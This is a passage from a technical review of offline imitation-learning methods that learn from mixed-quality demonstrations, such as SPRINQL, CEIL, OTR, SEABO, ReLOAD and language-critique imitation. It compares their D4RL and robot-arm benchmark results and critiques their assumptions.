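The main objective then penalises any difference between the reward that $Q$ implies and the reference reward $\bar r$. The blend weights each set in proportion to its average $\bar r$. A further term lowers the values of actions that the data does not support. SPRINQL has no adversarial discriminator, but it fits a separate reward model, so it is not strictly reward-free. Training also pulls the rewards within each set closer together, which makes it harder to recognise a novice's good actions.

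Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL on five simulated bodies and four robot arm tasks. In the tests with three graded sets, the data for the simulated bodies contained 1,000 expert transitions and 35,000 worse ones. The table gives average normalised returns. Weighted BC applies behavioural cloning to every set, using SPRINQL's weights.

| Test | DemoDICE | DWBC | Weighted BC | SPRINQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
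| Bodies, three sets | 12.1 | 21.0 | 31.9 | 78.3 |
| Robot arm, three sets | 6.6 | 41.7 | 7.0 | 68.2 |
| Bodies, two sets | 14.2 | 22.5 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Robot arm, two sets | 6.9 | 44.7 | 8.0 | 61.5 |

Weighted BC's low scores suggest that the weights alone help little. SPRINQL also performed worse when Hoang and colleagues removed either the reference reward or the matching of the blend, so it needs both.

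SPRINQL scored 27 points lower on the locomotion tasks when it had only an expert set and one suboptimal set, while DWBC, which doesn't use quality rankings, hardly changed. In this setting, DWBC beat SPRINQL on Hopper, 87.0 to 39.1, and on the reaching task, 98.2 to 93.9. Hoang and colleagues attribute SPRINQL's drop to the missing ranking, but these tests also used less data, with 25,000 suboptimal transitions for the locomotion tasks instead of 35,000.

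The data suits SPRINQL in two ways. First, the suboptimal datasets contain no hidden expert runs, which DWBC and DemoDICE are designed to find. Second, Hoang and colleagues made these datasets by adding random noise to an expert's actions, so the mistakes probably scatter around the right action instead of consistently favouring a wrong one. They acknowledge that SPRINQL needs plenty of suboptimal data with well-identified levels of expertise, but a log from unknown operators doesn't identify those levels.

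### CEIL: one policy for good and bad behaviour

CEIL, Liu and colleagues' own method, keeps the bad recordings in training but stops the policy from averaging them with the good ones. It has two parts:

1. An encoder compresses a stretch of each recording into a short list of numbers, the context $z$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to reproduce the recorded actions when it receives the state and the context.
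2. CEIL then searches for a context $z^*$ close to those of the expert's recordings and far from those of other behaviour. A further penalty keeps $z^*$ near contexts that occur in the data, because the policy's behaviour under an unfamiliar context could be anything.

Running the policy with $z^*$ should then produce expert behaviour. In the running example, a single recorded decision cannot identify its source, since both policies sometimes pick A. Over ten consecutive decisions, however, the expert picks A at least six times in more than 99% of cases, and the poor policy does so in fewer than 1%. A policy given this context can learn to pick A 90% of the time for the expert's sequences and 20% for the poor policy's, instead of 41% for both. CEIL therefore needs continuous sequences, each mostly from one source, rather than scattered transitions.

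In the D4RL comparison, CEIL's normalised return averaged 97.0 over twelve datasets, above the next best, DemoDICE, at 62.9. CEIL was weaker on HalfCheetah, where it averaged 44.7, below ORIL, SMODICE and DemoDICE. Removing the search term that compares contexts lowered CEIL's overall average to 79.3.

CEIL's lead depends heavily on having the expert's actions. When Liu and colleagues supplied only the expert's states, its average fell to 68.5, against 61.8 for SMODICE. On Hopper with medium data, it fell from 110.4 to 54.2, which is SMODICE's level. All these tests used 20 expert trajectories, and in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments, cloning had matched the expert with ten. The comparison has no cloning baseline, so the results don't show how much of CEIL's score comes from handling mixed data rather than from having enough expert demonstrations.

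### Mistakes in the expert set

In ReCOIL, the unlabelled set does not affect the exact target, but the expert set still defines it. If a fifth of the expert recordings in the running example came from the poor policy, the target would be to pick A with probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$, and ReCOIL's exact solution would do so however good the unlabelled data was. The squared consistency term cannot correct this, because it only spreads the scores from the expert set.

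Sikchi and colleagues list the assumption of high-quality demonstrations among ReCOIL's limitations, and Garg and colleagues warn that errors in expert data can propagate. The D4RL comparison does not measure the effect of such errors, because its single demonstration always came from a trained expert. If that demonstration were mislabelled, it would still be the whole imitation target, with no others to dilute it. CEIL has the same weakness, because it searches for its context near whatever data the user labels expert. SPRINQL depends on the user ranking all the demonstration sets correctly.

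## Scoring behaviour by distance, novelty or written critique

ORIL gets its reward from a classifier that treats unlabelled recordings as negative examples. Several later methods also score every recording and then run offline reinforcement learning, but they score each recording by how closely it resembles a demonstration. Because they don't use unlabelled recordings as negatives, they avoid labelling expert recordings as negative and don't need an estimate of what fraction of the unlabelled data is expert.

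Each of these methods computes or learns a score that reinforcement learning then maximises, so none is strictly reward-free. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies the best-known of them under offline reward labelling.

### OTR: aligning a trajectory with the expert's

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, introduce optimal transport reward labelling (OTR). It treats the states of an unlabelled trajectory and those of an expert trajectory as two piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to move one onto the other, much like the earth mover's distance in SoftDICE. Each of the $T$ unlabelled states carries $1/T$ of the earth, and all the expert states must receive equal amounts. If $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ is the amount that the cheapest plan moves from state $t$ to expert state $t'$, and $c$ is the cost of moving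 one unit, the reward is

$$r(s_t)=-\sum_{t'} c\big(s_t,s^E_{t'}\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

Luo and colleagues define the cost as cosine distance, which compares the directions of two state vectors, and compute the plan with a fast approximate solver.

Suppose an expert moves along a track through positions 0, 1 and 2, and the cost is the distance between positions. A trajectory that visits the same three positions has zero cost. One that stays at 0 for three steps must still be matched to all three expert positions, so each step gets $r=-(0+1+2)/9=-1/3$. OTR converts this to $5\exp(5Tr/|A|)$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $|A|$ is the number of action dimensions, here one. The matching trajectory therefore gets 5 per step and the stationary one about 0.03.

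OTR accounts for how often states occur, because every expert state must receive its share of the matching. In the running example, let A and B stand for the states they lead to, and suppose an expert trajectory contains nine As and one B. In an unlabelled trajectory with four As and six Bs, the As match expert As at zero distance, but five of the six Bs also have to be matched to expert As. All the distance therefore comes from the Bs, so A gets the higher reward.

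### SEABO: distance to the nearest expert step

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, do without the alignment. For each unlabelled transition, SEABO finds the closest transition in the demonstration and measures the Euclidean distance $d$ between them, counting the state, the action and the next state. The reward is

$$r=\alpha\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta d}{|A|}\right),$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ on most of the simulated bodies.

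On the track, the expert's two transitions are $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,1,2)$. An exact copy of either earns 1. Standing still at the start, $(0,0,0)$, is $\sqrt2=1.41$ from the nearer one and earns 0.49. Stepping back from 1 to 0, $(1,-1,0)$, is $\sqrt6=2.45$ away and earns 0.29.

SEABO needs only single transitions, so it can score fragments of trajectories, and it labels a million transitions in about a minute on ordinary processors. But the distance to the nearest expert transition does not reflect how often a behaviour appears in the expert set. In the running example, the expert set contains some recordings of B, so A and B both have a distance of zero and get a score of 1.

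The reinforcement learning that follows therefore does not favour A. All three methods in this group mostly use Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which estimates values only for actions recorded in the log, then imitates those actions, giving more weight to ones that look better than average. With equal rewards, IQL would copy the log and pick A 41% of the time. Real tasks are less extreme, because an expert's mistakes seldom match a novice's exactly.

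### ReLOAD: novelty as a sign of bad behaviour

Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, adapt random network distillation, a technique that exploration algorithms use to recognise unfamiliar situations. Their method, ReLOAD, starts with a neural network $f$ whose random weights never change. It trains a second network $g$ to reproduce the outputs of $f$ on expert transitions. The outputs have no meaning, but $g$ can only learn them where it has examples, so a large error suggests that a transition is unlike the expert's:

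$$r(s,s')=-\lVert f(s,s')-g(s,s')\rVert^2.$$

Suppose that for one transition $f$ outputs $(0.50,-0.20)$ and $g$ outputs $(0.48,-0.21)$. The squared distance between them is 0.0005. For another transition, the outputs are $(0.10,0.60)$ and $(0.40,0.20)$, and the squared distance is $0.09+0.16=0.25$. ReLOAD computes the reward as $10\exp(5r)$, where $r$ is the negative squared distance, which gives rewards of 9.98 and 2.87.

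Chaudhary and Behera present a theorem that the average error is higher on the log than on expert data. They assume that some part of the log outside the expert's range has a higher error than the expert data, then conclude that the outside region as a whole does too. This doesn't follow, because if the expert error is 0.1, and a tenth of the outside transitions have an error of 0.5 and the rest 0.01, the outside average is only about 0.06. Even a repaired theorem would only compare averages, not show that any particular good transition outscores a bad one.

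The paper also argues that non-expert data can't contaminate the reward, because $g$ never trains on non-expert transitions. This is true of the unlabelled set, but $g$ still learns any mistakes in the expert set. With enough training, the error of $g$ in the running example would fall to zero on both A and B. ReLOAD trains $g$ for only 100 iterations, or 10 on the simulated hand, so rarer transitions may keep a larger error. The length of training would then affect which behaviour gets a higher reward. The paper calls ReLOAD a reward-free framework, although $f$ and $g$ together are a learned reward model.

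### Results on D4RL

All three papers take the demonstration from the log itself, and in most tasks they choose the trajectory with the highest true return. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over nine datasets of simulated bodies, six in which an Ant crosses a maze, and eight with a simulated hand. All four reward methods use IQL.

| Source of the reward | Bodies | Mazes | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
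| True rewards, with IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 | 14.8 |
| ORIL | 65.4 | – | – |
| OTR | 76.2 | 64.0 | 15.3 |
| SEABO | 79.3 | 66.8 | 19.2 |
| ReLOAD | 81.5 | 70.8 | 20.7 |

With a single demonstration, a computed reward worked about as well as the true reward or slightly better. It also beat ORIL's classifier when both used the same learner. DemoDICE averaged 65.0 on the bodies.

Several details make the result less striking. Cloning only the best tenth of each log, selected by true return, averages 74.0 on the bodies, so picking out good trajectories could account for much of the benefit. On the hand tasks, almost all the points come from the pen task. Chaudhary and Behera describe ReLOAD as reliable at opening a door and moving a ball with cloned data, but it scored 1.7 and −0.1 on those tasks, about what random behaviour earns.

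ReLOAD's lead may also come partly from IQL's settings. On the simulated bodies, ReLOAD used a temperature of 6, whereas Luo and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used 3. This setting controls how strongly cloning favours the better actions. Chaudhary and Behera also list somewhat higher maze scores for the baselines, 65.2 with true rewards and 66.0 with OTR.

The formulas are sensitive to how the user measures distance. Lyu and colleagues found that SEABO performed worse when $\beta$ was too small or too large. When they replaced the exact search with an approximate one, HNSW, the average on the bodies fell from 79.3 to 42.9. An approximate search through one short trajectory should rarely miss the nearest transition by much, so the cause may be the scale of the distances it returned.

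None of these comparisons varies the expert fraction on its own. Luo et al. and Lyu et al. compare one demonstration with ten and find little difference, while Chaudhary and Behera compare one with five. Chaudhary and Behera also shrink the log to as little as a tenth of its size, which lowered ReLOAD's score on Walker2d with medium data only from 81.3 to 78.2. The D4RL sets differ both in how much good behaviour they contain and in which policies produced the rest.

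### How much of the machinery is needed?

Luo and colleagues had already found a hint that the alignment in OTR contributes little. They replaced the optimal transport plan with a uniform one, which makes the reward depend on a state's average distance from all the expert's states. The average score on the simulated locomotion tasks fell only from 76.2 to 73.4, and more than half of that drop came from a single Hopper dataset.

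Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, study the question systematically on 32 benchmarks. They compare OTR with three other rules:

- Min-Dist uses the distance to the nearest expert state, like SEABO but without actions or next states.
- Seg-Match divides the demonstration into as many segments as the trajectory has steps, and compares each state with the nearest one in its own segment.
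- TemporalOT is OTR with a limit on how far apart in time two matched states can be. It also compares short sequences instead of single states.

The track shows what each kind of matching can detect. The numbers are average distances per step.

| Trajectory | Min-Dist | OTR | Seg-Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (same as the expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 (never leaves the start) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
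| 2, 1, 0 (runs backwards) | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Min-Dist did not do badly on fixed logs, although one would expect it to. The next table gives averages over the nine datasets of simulated bodies for different reinforcement learning algorithms, each run after the scoring. ReBRAC is a more elaborate version of TD3+BC, with the same kind of cloning penalty. The rules use cosine distance unless the table lists another distance.

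| Learner | Min-Dist | Seg-Match | OTR | TemporalOT | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 75.5 | 78.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IQL, Euclidean distance | 76.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| TD3+BC | 66.9 | 66.6 | 70.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 |
| ReBRAC, default settings | 83.2 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| ReBRAC, tuned | 84.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

With tuned ReBRAC, the four rules score almost the same. Dong and colleagues conclude that closeness to the demonstration supplies most of the useful signal offline and that elaborate matching adds little once the learner is strong. The table supports this and also shows that the learner changes the score far more than the matching rule does. With IQL, switching from cosine to Euclidean distance moves OTR from last place to first and TemporalOT from second place to last.

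However, Dong and colleagues tuned ReBRAC by comparing settings on their simulator scores, which someone with only a fixed log could not do. At the default settings, Seg-Match scored only 2.4 on HalfCheetah with medium data, compared with 44.5 after tuning.

That dataset also helps explain why the true rewards still gave better results. Its best trajectory, which serves as the demonstration, has a normalised return of only 45.0. ReBRAC reached 65.6 on this dataset with the true rewards, but between 44 and 51 with the distance-based ones. Rewarding the learner for staying close to a mediocre trajectory gives it little incentive to improve on that trajectory.

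Temporal order mattered more in two other tests. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to as many as 20, performance declined with Min-Dist and OTR but held up with Seg-Match and TemporalOT. They suggest that with many demonstrations, a state is more likely to lie close to an expert state from the wrong phase of the task. The added demonstrations also had lower returns than the first, but this affected all four rules, so it can't explain the difference between them.

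In the other test, the learner had no log and gathered its own data on nine robot arm tasks. Min-Dist never succeeded. OTR's average success rate was 44%, against 50% for TemporalOT and 49% for Seg-Match with smoothed rewards. OTR succeeded fairly often without temporal constraints, which conflicts with Dong and colleagues' conclusion that online learning makes little or no progress without them. The track example suggests a narrower explanation, that a learner can score well under Min-Dist by never leaving the start, which OTR penalises. A fixed log probably prevents this failure because most of its recordings do leave the start.

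### Critiques in words

A distance, a prediction error and a discriminator's output are all single numbers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that a number can't describe what went wrong or how to correct it. They give every recorded state-action pair a short written critique and use the text to train the policy.

A rule-based program writes the critiques. It computes features such as the distance to an object or the status of the gripper. It then picks phrases that describe how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. Training has two stages:

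1. Fine-tune a small language model, the captioner, to produce the critique from the state and the action. This stage uses all the recordings, good and bad, after which the captioner's weights stay fixed.
2. Train the policy to copy the expert's actions, with an additional loss computed by the captioner.

Let $l$ be the critique of the expert's action $a_E$, $\hat a$ the policy's own action in the same state, and $\mu$ the captioner's probability for the text. The additional loss is

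$$\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\log\mu(l\mid s,a_E)-\mathbb{E}\log\mu(l\mid s,\hat a)\,\Big]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and the log-probabilities are averages per token (a word or part of one). If the captioner gives each token of the critique a probability of 0.8 after the expert's action and 0.4 after the policy's, the loss is $\log(0.8/0.4)=0.69$. The captioner is differentiable, so training can work out how to change the action to make the expert's critique more likely.

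In its standard form, this method is strictly reward-free, with no reward to maximise and no discriminator. It also has no false negatives, because the captioner learns to describe a recording rather than guess which set it came from. But the suboptimal recordings influence only the captioner. The policy trains only in the expert's states, so it never uses an unlabelled good run in the log as an example to copy.

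The policy learns to act so that the critique of the expert's action would also fit its own, rather than to follow the critique's advice. If the expert makes a mistake and the program describes it as one, the loss favours an action that deserves the same criticism.

Yang and colleagues added the critique loss to behaviour cloning (LC-BC) and to a diffusion policy (LC-DP), which generates an action by removing noise in small steps. The table shows success rates in percent on four of the eight tasks, with the average over all eight in the last column. Plain cloning and the plain diffusion policy use only the expert set.

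| Method | Sweep a block | Close a box | Push two blocks | Relocate a ball | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 76.0 | 54.8 | 34.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| DWBC | 66.0 | 64.8 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 67.1 |
| DemoDICE | 68.4 | 82.0 | 3.6 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| ILID | 92.4 | 69.6 | 28.4 | 80.8 | 74.7 |
| LC-BC | 90.0 | 80.4 | 47.2 | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| Diffusion policy | 94.0 | 64.8 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 79.1 |
| LC-DP | 96.8 | 69.2 | 88.0 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

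LC-BC had the best average of the first five methods mainly because it never did badly. Among those five, it was best outright on only two of the eight tasks, pushing blocks and hammering a nail. A plain diffusion policy matched LC-BC without using the suboptimal data, so changing the form of the policy helped about as much as the critiques did.

Yang and colleagues also compared LC-BC with offline reinforcement learning, using rewards derived from the same critiques. TD3+BC averaged 63.7%, and EDP, which trains a diffusion policy, averaged 78.0%. Keeping the critique loss but reducing each critique to a single number lowered LC-BC's average to 73.3%. Using categories instead of sentences gave 74.2%, although more than half of the gap between this version and LC-BC came from the hammer task.

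The comparison with DWBC, DemoDICE and ILID is uneven because the critique program contains hand-written knowledge about each task. That knowledge appears essential. On the box task, LC-BC succeeded 55.2% of the time with critiques from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, about the same as with randomly shuffled program critiques (55.6%) or no critiques (54.8%). The o4-mini critiques matched the program's on the action's quality 46% of the time and on movement advice 19%. A larger captioner raised LC-BC to 61.6% and LC-DP to 71.2%, which is slightly above LC-DP's result with the program's critiques. Newer models might write better critiques, but Yang and colleagues leave this to future work.

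One of their experiments measures contamination of the target directly. They replaced the separate expert set with stretches of the log in which the program approved 2, 3, 5 or 10 actions in a row. Requiring longer stretches gave a purer set. Every method then treated the selected data as expert.

| Task | True expert share of the selected data | BC | DWBC | DemoDICE | ILID | LC-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
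| Sweep | 23% | 53.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| | 34% | 65.3 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| | 52% | 72.7 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 84.0 |
| | 84% | 94.7 | 84.0 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 88.0 |
| Close a box | 33% | 50.0 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| | 49% | 55.3 | 52.7 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 78.0 |
| | 68% | 87.3 | 71.3 | 87.3 | 50.7 | 88.7 |
| | 87% | 84.7 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

On the sweeping task, plain cloning lost about 40 percentage points between the purest set and the most contaminated one, while LC-BC lost 16. However, plain cloning and ILID both beat LC-BC on that task with the purest set. A stricter filter selects less data, so the sets differ in size as well as purity.

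The experiment varies the expert share of the target, not of the unlabelled log, so it measures how well a method tolerates mislabelled demonstrations rather than how well it finds good ones hidden in the log. LC-BC also had an advantage, because the same program selected the data and wrote the critiques that LC-BC trained on.
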